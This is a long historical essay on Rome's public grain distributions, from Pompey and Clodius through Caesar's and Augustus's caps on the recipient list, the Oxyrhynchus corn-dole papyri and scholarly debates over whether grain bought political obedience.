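It is clearer that the office, once it existed, was useful to others as well as Pompey. In 56 BC, Dio says, senators who did not want him to have the Egyptian mission used his grain duties as their excuse. The next year Pompey used the same excuse himself. He had been given command of the Spanish provinces, but he sent deputies to govern them and stayed near Rome, on the grounds that he had to look after the grain supply. Vervaet (2020), in *No Grain of Salt*, counts the grain post as the third and last of Pompey's extraordinary proconsulships. Augustus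 later took on the same responsibility and kept it for life.

Pompey sent out agents for grain and sailed to Sicily, Sardinia and Africa himself. According to Plutarch, when his captains hesitated to leave port in a storm, he boarded first and told them, "To sail is necessary; to live is not." Plutarch says the markets then overflowed, but Cicero's letters from the time are less favorable. In February 56 BC Clodius's gangs shouted over Pompey as he spoke in court. Cicero told his brother that Clodius kept asking them who was starving the people to death, and they answered "Pompey". In April the senate voted Pompey 40 million sesterces for grain. Cicero wrote that money was short then and grain was still expensive.

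### Slaves freed for the grain

Pompey also faced a growing list of recipients. Dio writes that owners had freed many slaves in anticipation of the distribution, and that Pompey wanted to count them so that he could hand out the grain in an orderly way. Slaves formally freed by a Roman citizen became citizens themselves and could claim the ration if they lived in Rome.

Dio does not say what the owners gained, but Dionysius of Halicarnassus, writing some fifty years after Clodius's law, says that some masters freed slaves so that they would collect the monthly public grain and bring it to them. Even without that arrangement the owner gained. A freed slave usually still owed his former master, now his patron, a number of days' work that he had sworn to give, and the patron no longer had to feed him. The public ration of five modii a month matched the allowance Seneca mentions for a slave,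 so the treasury had taken over the cost of his food.

Clodius's law roughly doubled the yearly subsidy per man, from 85–115 sesterces to 180–210. An owner who freed a slave paid a tax of 5 percent of the slave's value, or 100 sesterces for a slave worth 2,000. About six months of free grain made up that amount.

Any payment to the poor could have this effect, because someone has usually been supporting them already and can stop when the state starts to pay. A patron who used to give his dependants grain could now send them to the public granary. Employers might also have found that men with bread at home would work for less, although no Roman source records this. The more a recipient still depends on someone else, the less of the benefit he keeps. A freedman who set up his own shop got the full benefit of the ration, while one who still lived in his patron's house probably got little.

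The arrangement was not entirely a fraud, however. The freed slave gained his liberty and citizenship, and any children he later had with a free wife would be free. He also took no grain from anyone else on the list, because the list had no upper limit yet. The treasury paid for his share, which may be why no source mentions complaints from citizens already on the list.

Dio says Pompey managed the registration fairly easily, thanks to his good sense and a plentiful supply of grain. There is no record that he removed anyone. Caesar found 320,000 names on the list ten years later, which suggests that Pompey's count organized it without shortening it.

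### Grain and the neighbourhood clubs

Clodius also drew support from Rome's *collegia*, local clubs that held feasts, kept up shrines and buried their members. Many were based on a trade or a neighbourhood. The senate had banned many of them in 64 BC as a danger to order, but Clodius legalised them again and organised new ones. Cicero describes him sitting at a platform in the Forum, openly signing up free men and slaves from every neighbourhood.

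Cicero wanted his listeners to think that these people were hired criminals. Russell warns against believing him, since Roman politicians routinely called their own audiences the Roman people and their opponents' audiences a rabble. She examines Cicero's charge that Clodius could fill a meeting only by ordering the shops to close. Closing would have cost shopkeepers and their workers a day's income, and nothing obliged them to spend the day listening to Clodius. Russell thinks Clodius modelled the closures on the old practice of suspending business in an emergency, as a symbolic claim that the matter was urgent and that the whole people supported him.

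The order of events helps to separate the effect of the clubs from that of the grain. In August 57 BC, while Clodius's man still ran the distribution, the people voted to bring Cicero home over Clodius's objections. This is weak evidence about the city's poor, because the assembly favoured richer voters and many had come from other Italian towns. The events of September are stronger evidence. Free grain was little use during a shortage, and the crowd that Clodius had helped to stir up ended up asking for Pompey.

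Losing control of the grain did not end Clodius's political career. In November his gangs drove off the builders at Cicero's house, set fire to the house of Cicero's brother and attacked Cicero himself on the Sacred Way. Cicero reported that Clodius was canvassing the city street by street, and a few weeks later Clodius was elected aedile. Late in 56 BC a group of knights, the rich men who ranked just below senators, surrounded him outside the senate house, and Dio says that people came running with fire to save him. By then Pompey had controlled the grain for a year, although Clodius had recently gone over to his side.

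The grain probably won Clodius goodwill across the city, but the next man to fill the granaries could win it away. The clubs, which had officers and meeting places, gave Clodius men who would turn up and who knew where to find each other. In January 52 BC, the men of his rival Milo killed Clodius on a road outside Rome. A crowd carried his body into the senate house and burned it on a pyre of benches, tables and clerks' notebooks, and the building burned down with it. According to the ancient commentator Asconius, Sextus Cloelius led the crowd.

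## Who was on the list, from Caesar to the Oxyrhynchus papyri

Clodius's free grain went to any citizen in Rome who claimed it, and Pompey's register of 56 BC listed the claimants without limiting their number. In 46 BC Julius Caesar found 320,000 men on the list and removed more than half of them. He also tried to cap the list permanently, which Augustus later achieved. From then on, a citizen could meet every condition and still receive no grain because the list was full.

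### Caesar's count, street by street

Citizens normally registered in person before a magistrate in a public place. Suetonius reports in *The Life of Julius Caesar* that Caesar's officials instead went street by street and got their information from the owners of apartment blocks. Landlords knew who lived in their buildings, so this was a good test of residence but a weaker test of citizenship. Landlords might also protect their tenants, since free grain helped tenants pay the rent.

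The new register had 150,000 names. The 170,000 men who lost their places had drawn about 10 million modii a year, worth 31 to 36 million sesterces at the prices the state paid in Sicily. Suetonius doesn't say who they were, but he writes that Caesar settled 80,000 citizens in colonies overseas. If all of them came off the grain list, they account for just under half of the cut. Some of the others had probably died, moved away or registered twice. Caesar may also have picked a round number and made the list fit it. Plutarch, in his life of Caesar, mistook the new register for a census of the whole people and thought the drop showed how many the civil wars had killed.

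Caesar wanted no more mass meetings to revise the list, so he ordered the praetors, the magistrates who ran the courts, each year to replace recipients who had died with citizens who were not on it. Suetonius's word for this, *subsortitio*, means drawing lots for substitutes.

A bronze tablet from Heraclea in southern Italy, probably of about the same date, sets out rules for a list of people to be refused grain. Certain people had to declare themselves to a magistrate, who posted their names where officials gave out the grain. An official who gave grain to any of them owed the treasury 50,000 sesterces for every modius. The start of the text is lost, and historians still argue about who these people were.

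### Augustus and the 200,000 places

Caesar's cap did not hold. The evidence is the *Res Gestae*, Augustus's own record of his achievements, which Ancient Roman History 31-14's *Augustus and the Plebs* quotes in translation. Each of his gifts to the plebs between 44 and 12 BC, including one of grain, reached at least 250,000 men. In 5 BC he gave 60 denarii each to 320,000 of the city plebs. In 2 BC he gave the same sum to those "who were then receiving public grain", a little over 200,000 people.

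According to Cassius Dio, whose history of these years survives partly in a later abridgement, Augustus closed the previously unlimited grain list at 200,000. Suetonius writes in *The Life of Augustus* that Augustus revised the list street by street, as Caesar had. If the 320,000 men of 5 BC all drew grain, 120,000 of them then lost it. But Augustus describes the two groups in different words, so the larger one may have been all the citizen men in the city, some of whom had never had a ration. Either way, about three in eight of the 320,000 had no place on the list afterwards.

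Augustus had once promised the people a cash gift, then learned that owners had freed many slaves, who had become citizens in time to claim it. Suetonius says that he refused to pay anyone who had not been included in the promise, and gave the rest less than he had promised so that the sum he had set aside would be enough. Once the total was fixed, extra names could reduce everyone else's share, so men already on the list had a reason to want it kept short, which they had not had under Clodius.

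The number of grain recipients stayed near 200,000 for two centuries. In AD 202 the emperor Septimius Severus gave ten gold pieces to each recipient and each soldier of his guard. Dio, who was alive at the time, puts the cost at 200 million sesterces. Ten gold pieces were worth 1,000 sesterces, so 200,000 people shared the gift, perhaps 10,000 of them soldiers.

### Citizenship, residence, sex and age

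A recipient had to be a Roman citizen and live in Rome. Freed slaves with citizenship qualified, whatever their religion. Philo, a Jewish philosopher from Alexandria who visited Rome around AD 40, writes that most of the city's Jews were freed captives with Roman citizenship. He says that when a distribution fell on the Sabbath, Augustus had the officials keep the Jews' share until the next day.

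Places went to males, so a citizen widow had no ration of her own. The rule on age is less clear. Suetonius says that boys had to be in their eleventh year to share in emperors' gifts until Augustus let in younger ones. The papyrologist John Rea (1972), in *The Oxyrhynchus Papyri Volume XL*, suspects a copying error. A scribe who dropped the last stroke of XIV would have turned "fourteenth" into "eleventh", and fourteen was roughly when a Roman boy became an adult citizen. Some much younger children got places later. The emperor Trajan added nearly 5,000 freeborn children around AD 99. The epitaph of Gaius Sergius Alcimus, who died at three, records the day and the counter at which he drew his grain.

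Scholars also disagree about whether citizens who had moved to Rome from elsewhere had to buy the right to grain from the state. Denis van Berchem's *Les distributions de blé et d'argent à la plèbe romaine* (1939), which shaped most later work on the dole, argued that they did. Rea objects that such sales would have let newcomers bypass the lottery at the expense of men born in the city, and that some ancient writer would surely have mentioned such a serious loss. Neither argument is strong. Ancient writers say so little about the rules that their silence is weak evidence, and van Berchem relies largely on a few legal texts about tickets that may concern only freed slaves.

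### Tickets, counters and assigned days

Augustus wanted to hand out tickets for four months' grain three times a year, because monthly collections took people away from their work too often. The people asked him to go back to the monthly system, and he did. Suetonius gives no reason for the request, but four months' grain was 20 modii, or about 130 kg of wheat, which is a lot to carry home and store in a rented room. The story shows that recipients could get the emperor to change how he delivered the grain, at least when it cost him nothing.

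Virlouvet's *Tessera Frumentaria* (1995), the main study of how the distributions worked, begins with the usual account. In this account, all recipients collected their grain on the same day of the month until the reign of Claudius (AD 41 to 54), presumably at several places in the city. Claudius then opened the Porticus Minucia Frumentaria, a colonnaded building where officials assigned each man a day and a numbered counter. An inscription left by an imperial freedman, Tiberius Claudius Januarius, mentions day 14 and counter 42.

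If 42 counters opened 30 days a month, each served about 160 men a day, who were owed 800 modii in total, or about 5 tonnes of wheat. Serving the whole list on a single day would have taken a million modii, about 6,500 tonnes. Virlouvet finds the evidence for a single distribution day weaker than historians had assumed, and the tonnage is a practical reason to doubt it too. Most scholars think that clerks only checked entitlements at the Porticus and that recipients then collected the grain from a granary, though van Berchem rejected this two-stage procedure.

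Nobody has identified a grain ticket, or *tessera frumentaria*, with certainty. The Russian historian Michael Rostovtzeff thought that many small lead tokens decorated with ears of corn or grain measures were tickets. He also believed that in the first century AD the name came to mean a permanent identity document. Van Berchem thought the lead pieces were counters for an abacus and that the real tickets were wooden tablets. Virlouvet began her research with the lead tokens in collections in Paris, Rome and Lyon, but concluded that they were too obscure to start from.

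### Tickets left in wills

Four passages in the *Digest*, a collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in AD 533, discuss grain tickets that people bought or left to others. The jurists who wrote these passages lived in the second and early third centuries.

In one, the jurist Paul considers Titius, who dies after someone has left him a ticket. Some lawyers thought the legacy lapsed at his death. Paul disagrees because he treats it as a legacy of the ticket's value in money, and he says the same of a post in the public service. In another, Titia asks in her will for a ticket to be bought for Seius, who has already obtained one by the time she dies. Paul rules that Seius should have the price instead. Scaevola discusses a patron who wanted his heir to buy his freedman a place in a "tribe", one of the 35 divisions of the citizen body. The heir delayed until the freedman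 died. Scaevola holds that the patron's heir owes the freedman's heir the value of the place, plus whatever the freedman would have received from it. Ulpian says that heirs must carry out a bequest of tickets to freedmen at Rome, even if most of the estate is in the provinces.

These rulings are hard to reconcile with a list that officials filled by lot. Rea proposes that they all concern freed slaves. Some freed slaves had only a lesser status, called Latin, but could earn full citizenship through certain public services that cost money. A late ancient note on the poet Persius says that all slaves who became citizens on being freed received the grain, so a patron who paid for the service was in effect buying his freedman the grain.

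The explanation is neat, but only two of the four passages mention freedmen, and Seius's case is hard to fit with it. Rea translates the phrase describing how Seius got his ticket, *ex causa lucrativa*, as "by paying for it", and suggests that he had performed one of these services. In Roman law, however, the phrase normally means that someone acquired a thing without paying. Seius therefore seems to have got his place free, while Titia's heirs could have bought him one, which would mean there were two ways onto the list.

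For a man with 20 years to live, a place on the list was worth 2,000 to 2,400 sesterces in cash, assuming 6 percent interest and free grain worth 180 to 210 sesterces a year. That was more than two years' pay for a legionary under Augustus. The satirist Juvenal advises a teacher of public speaking to find other work before he loses the small sum that buys a cheap grain ticket. Either the market price was well below this estimate or, as seems likelier, Juvenal was exaggerating how little teachers earned.

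So a place had a price, and a court would enforce a promise to buy one. But in other ways it was not like property. In none of the four cases does a holder's own place pass to his heir, who gets money instead. The state could also cancel places, and no source mentions compensation for the 170,000 men Caesar removed.

### A citizen's privilege

A man's character did not affect whether he received the public grain. In *On Benefits*, the philosopher Seneca wrote that thieves, perjurers and adulterers received it like anyone else on the list, because what people get as citizens, rather than as good men, goes to the good and the bad alike.

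Eligibility did not depend on need either. A shopkeeper with a comfortable income kept his ration, while slaves, foreigners and citizens without a place on the list got nothing, however hungry they were. The MIT table's figure of 520,000 recipients and dependants leaves between a third and a half of the city outside the scheme. Zapruder World's *Food Provisioning and Social Control in Ancient Rome* describes how owners gave slaves rations and patrons gave their dependants food or money, though not everyone had a patron. It also quotes the historian Christophe Badel, who observed that food rioters came from "the world of the shop", not from the starving.

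Historians of the ancient world describe a civic model of distribution, in which a community shares its resources among its members. Greek cities followed it when they divided the profits of a silver mine or sold grain cheaply in a crisis, and Athens checked its citizen roll before sharing out a gift of grain. But Osborne's introduction to the essay collection *Poverty in the Roman World* reports that the historian Moses Finley saw Rome as an exception. Finley pointed out that ancient writers all treated the free grain of 58 BC as relief that the poor had won after a struggle. Osborne attributes the difference to the size of the city and to the army. Once Rome recruited men without land, large numbers of discharged soldiers could threaten the government, and the government had to feed landless citizens all the time, not only in a crisis.

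Finley's evidence concerns what people thought the grain was for, but the rules reserved it for citizens. This helped many poor people, because most citizens in Rome were poor, but it missed the poorest. Recipients were proud of their places. About twenty inscriptions mention them, and one man's epitaph lists his public grain next to his membership of a freeborn tribe. Virlouvet criticises older historians who compared the dole to modern social security, but she also warns against treating it as a purely political honour. The grain itself was useful even to recipients who valued the status.

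### The corn dole at Oxyrhynchus

Nobody has found the Roman register. The best evidence for how such a list worked comes from Oxyrhynchus, a district capital in Egypt about 160 km south of modern Cairo, whose inhabitants threw their waste paper on rubbish heaps that stayed dry for centuries. *Archive of the corn dole of Oxyrhynchus* (2004), a guide on the ancient-texts website Trismegistos, counts 46 documents that certainly belong to the archive. They date from AD 268 to 272 and include applications, registers, totals by district and officials' letters.

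Almost every applicant has the name Aurelius. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla, whose family name it was, had made nearly all free people in the empire Roman citizens. Roman citizenship alone could therefore no longer keep the list short, and Oxyrhynchus used local status instead. Its three groups had 4,000 places between them:

| Group | How a man got in | Places | Men on surviving counts |
|---|---|---|---|
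| *Epikrithentes* ("scrutinised") | Inherited local status, then a lottery | 3,000 | 2,928 |
| *Rhemboi* ("sundries") | Unpaid public service | 900 | 635; about 750 on another count |
| *Homologoi* (meaning disputed) | Special concession | 100 | 93 |

If the town had 20,000 to 30,000 inhabitants, as historians often estimate, between one in five and one in eight people had a place, compared with about one in five at Rome. The ration was probably the same as at Rome. One damaged application seems to allot 900 men 900 artabas of grain, or one each, and Rea calculates that the usual artaba, an Egyptian measure, held exactly five Roman modii. At that ration, the full list would have taken about 1,560 tonnes of wheat a year.

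A man reached the largest group in stages. At about fourteen he went through *epikrisis*, a status check in which his family had to show that both his parents belonged to the town's privileged class. That class had long paid a reduced poll tax, and it excluded villagers in the surrounding countryside, where the grain grew. The phylarch, the official responsible for one of twelve districts, then used the public records to list the men who qualified. When a recipient died, a lottery decided who took his place. The winner had to show his documents to a board of examiners appointed by the town council and answer to his name at a roll call. Rea thinks the roll call was mainly meant to stop impostors. Everyone still waiting for a place had a reason to speak up if a stranger answered.

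An application from January 270 shows how much checking this involved. Aurelius Sarapion, aged twenty, applied for the place of Theon, a dead man from his own quarter, Gymnasium Street. Sarapion could not write, so a man named Heracles signed for him. A scrutineer confirmed that Sarapion was the person who had passed the check, and an official acting for the phylarch confirmed that he had answered at the roll call. Two witnesses then declared that they recognised him. Three other lottery winners from the same year were also twenty, so officials may have entered men in the draw by age group.

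Many of the other papers come from men the system had missed. A phylarch had left some of them off his list, and the council gave anyone with a claim three months to come forward. Aurelius Melas had not brought proof of his descent to his examination and sent it in later. Another man had missed his roll call because he was away following the army, and applied in June 272 with his status certificate. Aurelius Sarapiades applied on behalf of his foster-brother, who was apparently of weak mind and had never gone through *epikrisis*. The official admitted him to the *rhemboi*. Rea treated the applications as the normal way onto the register. According to Trismegistos, the historian Jean-Michel Carrié disagrees. He argues that phylarchs enrolled men automatically, so the applications only asked for an examination or complained of a mistake.

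The *rhemboi* earned their places on the list by performing liturgies, the compulsory, unpaid jobs on which towns in Roman Egypt depended, such as driving donkeys for public transport. Freed slaves could get grain only this way. Rea thinks the ration helped to attract volunteers or to console men who had not wanted the job. No such exchange of work for grain is on record for the dole at Rome. The town's need for their work gave the *rhemboi* some bargaining power, but not much, because the authorities could force them to serve.

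The smallest group, the *homologoi*, is the hardest to explain because only two applications for it survive. One comes from Aurelius Heracleon, who was officially known as the son of his mother, Isis, because he had no legal father. Rea concluded that the *homologoi* were illegitimate sons of mothers from the privileged class, and that the town admitted them as a favour because they could not pass *epikrisis*. Nowak (2017), in *Get Your Free Corn*, points out that the town's privileged tax class did accept fatherless children and freed slaves. Since neither appears among the *epikrithentes*, she argues that the dole originally followed the stricter rules of the gymnasium class, a hereditary Greek elite, and that the town later added groups for people those rules excluded.

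Nowak's theory explains why the list had three parts, but there is little evidence for it. Fewer than 100 names of applicants and recipients survive from a scheme with about 4,000 places, so fatherless men might be missing by chance. No applicant claims to belong to the gymnasium class, and one says he belongs to the wider class. The absence of freed slaves from the other two parts of the list is better evidence, because a set of model headings for the registers mentions them only among the *rhemboi*.

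Rea describes the dole as a perquisite of the town's privileged middle classes. The rules support him, since applicants did not have to show that they were poor. But most of the applicants whose signatures survive needed someone to write for them, so not all of them were wealthy or educated men.

The registers list a series of months beside each man's name, but Carrié concludes that officials gave out the grain only five times a year, three to six months late. In one notice, distributors whose term was ending told people who still held their tokens to bring them in immediately. Rea infers that a token was valid only while the officials who issued it were in office.

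### Whether Rome kept the lottery

Van Berchem believed that Augustus gave up both the fixed number and Caesar's lottery. Rea used the papyri to argue that the lottery continued at Rome. He thought that Oxyrhynchus had copied the Roman system fairly recently, since a privilege so closely tied to Roman citizenship could hardly have spread before Caracalla's grant of citizenship in AD 212. Because the town would not have copied rules that Rome had long abandoned, he concluded that Rome must still have been drawing lots. Rea also cited a speech by the younger Pliny, who says that Trajan's cash gift in AD 99 included people who had replaced those struck off the list.

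The argument about dates is the weak point. Nowak discusses three grain applications from Hermopolis, another Egyptian town, written in Nero's reign (AD 54 to 68), and Rea himself publishes evidence of a distribution at Antinoopolis in the 160s. If Egyptian towns already had grain doles in the first century, Oxyrhynchus could have preserved early Roman rules after the capital had dropped them. Nowak calls an early date for the Oxyrhynchus dole only a hypothesis.

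Severus's gift of AD 202 is better evidence against van Berchem, at least on the fixed number, because a list that stayed near 200,000 for two centuries must have had a limit. A limit does not prove there was a lottery, since officials could also have sold places or given them to favourites, but the lottery is the only method any source describes for filling a dead man's place.

If Rome did keep it, most men had a long wait. If 3 or 4 percent of the recipients died each year, a plausible rate for adults in an ancient city, 6,000 to 8,000 places would have opened up for the 120,000 or so citizens without one. A man's chance in any year would then have been between one in twenty and one in fifteen, and lower if freed slaves joined without a draw.

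## Emperor, officials and crowd: what control of the grain bought

In 22 BC Augustus took personal charge of Rome's grain supply, and later emperors kept control of it. The officials who handled the grain now answered to the emperor, much as Sextus Cloelius had answered to Clodius, and the men on the register had no part in choosing them. Several ancient writers thought this control had made the capital obedient to the emperors. The French historian Paul Veyne doubted that rulers gave in order to win obedience, and Bret Devereaux doubts that Romans obeyed because of the grain. The riots of the period can help test all three views.

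### Senators at the counter, a knight in charge

Augustus left the public side of the dole to senators. At first, two former praetors a year oversaw the distribution. A few years later, Cassius Dio writes, he had each serving magistrate nominate one former praetor, and four of the nominees were chosen by lot to serve in turn. If they split the year evenly, each had about three months, too short to win a following among the recipients.

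Buying, moving and storing the grain was the more powerful job. During a severe famine in AD 6, Augustus put former consuls in charge of grain and bread, so that shops would sell only a fixed amount to each person. He also doubled the ration of everyone on the register. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Emperor and the Plebs*, a set of lecture slides, dates the permanent post of prefect of the grain supply (*praefectus annonae*) to between AD 8 and 14. The prefect was a knight and owed the post entirely to the emperor, whereas senators competed with one another for office and popularity. He could also stay long enough to learn the work. Gaius Turranius was prefect when Augustus died in AD 14 and still held the post in 48.

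An honest prefect could become popular himself. Tacitus, a senator and historian writing in the early second century, says the people liked Faenius Rufus because he managed the grain without making money from it. In AD 62 Nero made Rufus joint commander of his guard, partly because of this popularity.

At Ostia, the port at the mouth of the Tiber, the prefect's deputy handled measurement, payment and storage, as Ruter describes. The prefect supplied the dole from the granaries in Rome and could also sell grain to lower the market price. The state had once rented many of these granaries from private owners, but the emperors gradually bought or confiscated them.

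The emperors had war fleets but no merchant fleet, so they had to make the grain trade attractive to private shipowners. Suetonius, in *The Life of Claudius*, reports that Claudius promised to cover merchants' losses in storms and offered large rewards to people who built grain ships. A citizen who built one was exempt from a law that limited what unmarried and childless people could inherit. Later emperors excused shipowners from civic duties if they made one ship of about 340 tons, or several of about 70, available to the state. The dole alone would have filled some 230 of the larger ships each year.

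Shipowners got these terms because they could refuse to sail. Villagers in Egypt had to hand over the grain they grew, and rich men there had to supply donkeys to carry it, so nobody offered them bounties. Most recipients in Rome were in a different position, because the supply did not depend on them doing anything.

### The only benefactor in the city

Senators had long feared that a private man who fed the poor might make himself king, as the story of Spurius Maelius shows. Augustus had more to lose from such a man than the senate had, and he dealt harshly with one who came close.

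Marcus Egnatius Rufus, an aedile in the 20s BC, used his own slaves and hired men to fight fires in the city. The people refunded what he had spent in office and illegally elected him praetor. He then published a notice that he had handed the city over to his successor undamaged. Cassius Dio writes that the leading men were indignant, Augustus most of all. In 19 BC Egnatius tried to stand for consul, but the consul overseeing the election rejected his candidacy. The authorities then accused him of plotting to kill Augustus, and he died in prison. The main source for the plot is Velleius Paterculus, an officer who served under Augustus's successor Tiberius and admired the imperial family, so we have only the government's side.

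In AD 6 Augustus provided the service himself by forming a fire brigade of freed slaves in seven divisions, again with a knight in command. According to Cassius Dio, he expected to disband it soon but kept it because it proved so useful.

Nobody could match his spending either. The cash gifts to the city's people that Augustus lists in the *Res Gestae* total about 500 million sesterces between 44 and 2 BC. A single gift of 400 sesterces a head cost him at least 100 million. He required senators to own property worth 1 million, so that gift equalled the minimum fortunes of a hundred senators. Ancient Roman History 31-14 estimates that a family in Rome needed about 250 sesterces a year for bare subsistence and perhaps three times as much for its real living costs. The gift therefore covered about six months of those costs.

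Augustus also held a tribune's powers for life without being a tribune. These included the right to propose laws, which Gracchus and Clodius had used to create and enlarge the dole. Tribunes still existed, but historians know of no later grain law that one of them passed on his own initiative.

The emperors also gave the poor work. An engineer offered Vespasian (AD 69 to 79) a cheap way of hauling heavy columns up to the Capitol. Vespasian rewarded him but refused to use the invention, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons." The story suggests he saw paying wages on public building sites as part of the same duty as distributing grain.

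Coins spread the idea that the grain came from the emperor. Late in Nero's reign the mint began to show Annona, a goddess who personified the food supply and had no myths of her own, beside Ceres, the much older goddess of crops. The coins were inscribed *Annona Augusti*, "the emperor's Annona", and usually showed her with a horn of plenty, a grain measure and the prow of a ship. Septimius Severus was still issuing such coins about 140 years later.

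The coins did not protect Nero. In AD 68, while he was raising money and troops against the rebel governor Galba, he became hated for profiting from the high price of grain, according to the passage of Suetonius that Morgan (2009) examines in *The publica fames of a.d. 68*. Hungry people then heard that a ship from Alexandria had brought sand for the court wrestlers. Because emperors took credit for the grain supply, people also blamed them for shortages. But Nero fell because his guard deserted him, and he killed himself soon afterwards.

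### Grain as the price of obedience

Near the start of the *Annals*, Tacitus writes that Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts, the people with grain and everyone with the pleasures of peace, then gradually took over the work of the senate, the magistrates and the laws. This is the best-known ancient statement that grain brought political power. Ruter reads it as crediting Augustus's rise to his skill in organising the food supply.

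Tacitus's explanation is broader, because grain is only one of three attractions in the sentence and he also explains why other groups gave in. The boldest nobles had died in the civil wars or in the political killings that went with them. The survivors had done well out of the change, and in Michael Grant's translation, which *Slavish Obedience* (2022) quotes, they preferred "the security of the existing arrangement" to the dangers of the old one. The provinces did not object either, because they had suffered under greedy governors and corrupt courts. They included the people who supplied the grain, who may well have preferred one distant ruler to a new governor every year but kept supplying it.

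Juvenal wrote his tenth satire at about the same time. Its passage on "bread and circuses" describes the fall of Sejanus, the commander of Tiberius's guard, who was killed on Tiberius's orders in AD 31. The crowd cheers as workmen melt down Sejanus's statues. Juvenal says that the same people would have hailed him as emperor within the hour if his plot had succeeded. If Juvenal is right, bread and games made the crowd willing to accept whoever was in power and kept providing them, rather than loyal to a particular emperor.

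Fronto, a senator who taught the future emperor Marcus Aurelius, praised Trajan's political sense in the 160s, writing that grain and entertainments in particular kept a hold on Rome's people. He thought that neglecting serious matters did more harm, but that neglecting amusements made a ruler more unpopular. He also considered gifts of money less useful than shows, because the gifts appeased only the men on the grain register, one at a time, while shows pleased the whole city.

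Fronto's comparison is useful because he notices who was on the list. A benefit for 200,000 registered men could not by itself keep a city of up to a million quiet. The dancer Pylades had made the case for the shows to Augustus more than a century earlier. Cassius Dio reports that when Augustus scolded him for quarrelling with a rival, Pylades answered that it suited the emperor for the people to spend their spare time on dancers.

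These passages show that people close to power believed in the method, but they are weaker evidence that it worked, because Tacitus, Juvenal and Fronto never asked anyone who received the grain.

### Giving as a mark of rank

Paul Veyne's *Le pain et le cirque* ("Bread and Circuses", 1976) is the largest study of public giving in the ancient world. It popularised among historians the word "euergetism", from the Greek for benefactor, for the gifts of the rich to their cities. BMCR's *Benefaction and rewards in the ancient Greek city* (2022), a review of a later book on the subject, summarises his view. Wealthy men gave to display their superiority and mark their distance from everyone else. They enjoyed giving and got nothing specific in return, and Veyne denied that they gave to keep people out of politics. On this view, an emperor fed Rome because generosity was part of being emperor. Jon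 Elster, in the London Review of Books' *Irrational Politics*, used the book as a model for studying political behaviour that involves no calculation.

Some of Augustus's behaviour fits Veyne's account well. When people complained that wine was scarce and expensive, Augustus replied that his son-in-law Agrippa had built enough aqueducts to keep anyone from going thirsty. When they demanded a gift he had promised, he said he was a man of his word. When they demanded one he had not promised, he rebuked their impudence in a proclamation and said he would not give it, though Suetonius says he had been intending to. If he had simply been buying support, he might have been glad to learn what people wanted, but he wanted the gift to be his own idea.

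But a calculating ruler might do the same, to keep crowds from learning that shouting worked. The timing of Augustus's gifts also looks calculated. He gave the people four times their usual grain in 28 BC, 400 sesterces a head in 24 BC and twelve extra distributions of grain in 23 BC, when his position was newest, and the gifts became rarer once he was secure. His last two cash gifts, in 5 and 2 BC, came in the years when he presented his grandsons Gaius and Lucius to the public as adults. These gifts displayed the dynasty, as Veyne would expect, but they were also a sensible way to prepare for the succession.

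Later scholars have mostly dropped Veyne's idea that benefactors got nothing back. Marc Domingo Gygax treats Greek public giving as an exchange in which cities repaid donors with crowns, statues and seats of honour. Sometimes a city honoured a man first, so that he would feel obliged to give. Similarly, in Rome in 2 BC, the senate, the knights and the people named Augustus Father of his Country, and he gave 240 sesterces to each man on the grain register, though no ancient source records that one was in return for the other.

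The difference between these motives mattered to recipients if an emperor ever considered ending the distributions. A ruler who gave grain only to secure obedience could stop once he had enough soldiers to enforce it, but one who gave to show his rank would lose prestige by stopping. That protected recipients even when they were weak, as long as rulers still saw feeding citizens as a mark of greatness.

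### Votes, soldiers and peace

Devereaux points out that in Juvenal's poem the people first become unable to sell their votes, then stop caring about public affairs, and only then wish for bread and circuses. About thirty lines later, Juvenal mentions an unnamed man who broke the Romans in and brought them under his whip. Devereaux takes Juvenal to mean that force, not bread, had taken away the people's power, though the poet despises them for accepting the loss.

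The history of Roman elections supports this order. Augustus restored elections after the civil wars. Suetonius reports that on voting days he gave 1,000 sesterces to each member of his own two tribes, so that they would not look for bribes from the candidates. That was more than a legionary's yearly pay and about five years' worth of free grain. Few voters can have earned so much from an ordinary candidate, but a vote clearly still had a price. In AD 14 Tiberius moved the real choice of magistrates below consul from the assembly to the senate. According to Tacitus, the people complained only with idle talk, and senators were glad to save the money they had spent on bribes. The dole did not change, so it did not replace what voters had lost.

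Devereaux's second argument is that Caesar and Augustus, who created the monarchy, both limited the dole. This is a good answer to the claim that politicians enlarged the dole until the people handed over the republic. It explains Augustus's generosity less convincingly, because he limited the permanent entitlement, which belonged in some degree to the recipients, while giving extra grain and cash himself when he chose.

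His third argument compares the cost of the dole, which he puts at 60 million sesterces a year, with that of the army under Augustus, which was well over 400 million. Ancient Roman History 31-14 puts the dole at only about 30 million. By these figures the grain cost between 7 and 15 percent as much as the soldiers, which disproves the old complaint that the dole ruined the state. The low cost does not show that the grain bought nothing, since a ruler could have kept the capital quiet cheaply. The comparison is more useful as a sign of whose support an emperor needed most. Augustus spent far more on soldiers because they had made him ruler and could replace him.

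Finally, Devereaux argues that the Romans accepted one-man rule because they were exhausted by war. Between 91 and 31 BC, Italy supplied about 170,000 soldiers a year, as many as in the worst years of the war against Hannibal, by an estimate he calls rough and probably somewhat high. Roman armies fought each other, and victors killed their political enemies and confiscated land. Hardly anyone alive in 31 BC could remember the republic working properly. Augustus stopped the fighting, and an Altar of Peace in Rome celebrated the peace he had brought.

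This explains far more of the empire than grain can. Augustus counted 4,063,000 citizens in 28 BC. Historians disagree about whether that figure includes women and children, but on either reading the 200,000 men on the later grain list were only about 5 to 15 percent of adult male citizens. The dole could not have won over the rest, who lived elsewhere in Italy and overseas. In Rome, though, peace and grain were hard to separate, because civil war had interrupted the city's grain shipments. People there who were grateful for peace were partly grateful for cheaper bread. Tacitus names both in one sentence, and Devereaux is arguing against people who remember only the grain.

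### What crowds could win

In 22 BC Rome suffered a flood, an epidemic and a famine, and people blamed Augustus's absence from the consulship that year. Cassius Dio says that they shut the senators in their meeting place and threatened to burn it down with them inside unless they voted to make him dictator. Then they took the 24 bundles of rods that a dictator's attendants carried and went to Augustus, begging him to accept the office and to take charge of the grain supply as Pompey had done. He took charge of the grain supply but refused the dictatorship, tearing his clothes when he could not calm them any other way. Dio remarks that Augustus already had more power than a dictator and avoided the hatred that came with the title.

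Augustus boasted in the *Res Gestae* that he had freed the city from danger within a few days, at his own expense. The voyage from Egypt took longer than that, so he must have bought or released grain already in Italy, or else the news that he was in charge persuaded dealers to sell. *Augustus, the Roman Plebs and the Dictatorship 22 BCE and Beyond* stresses how modest the grain office was compared with the dictatorship he turned down.

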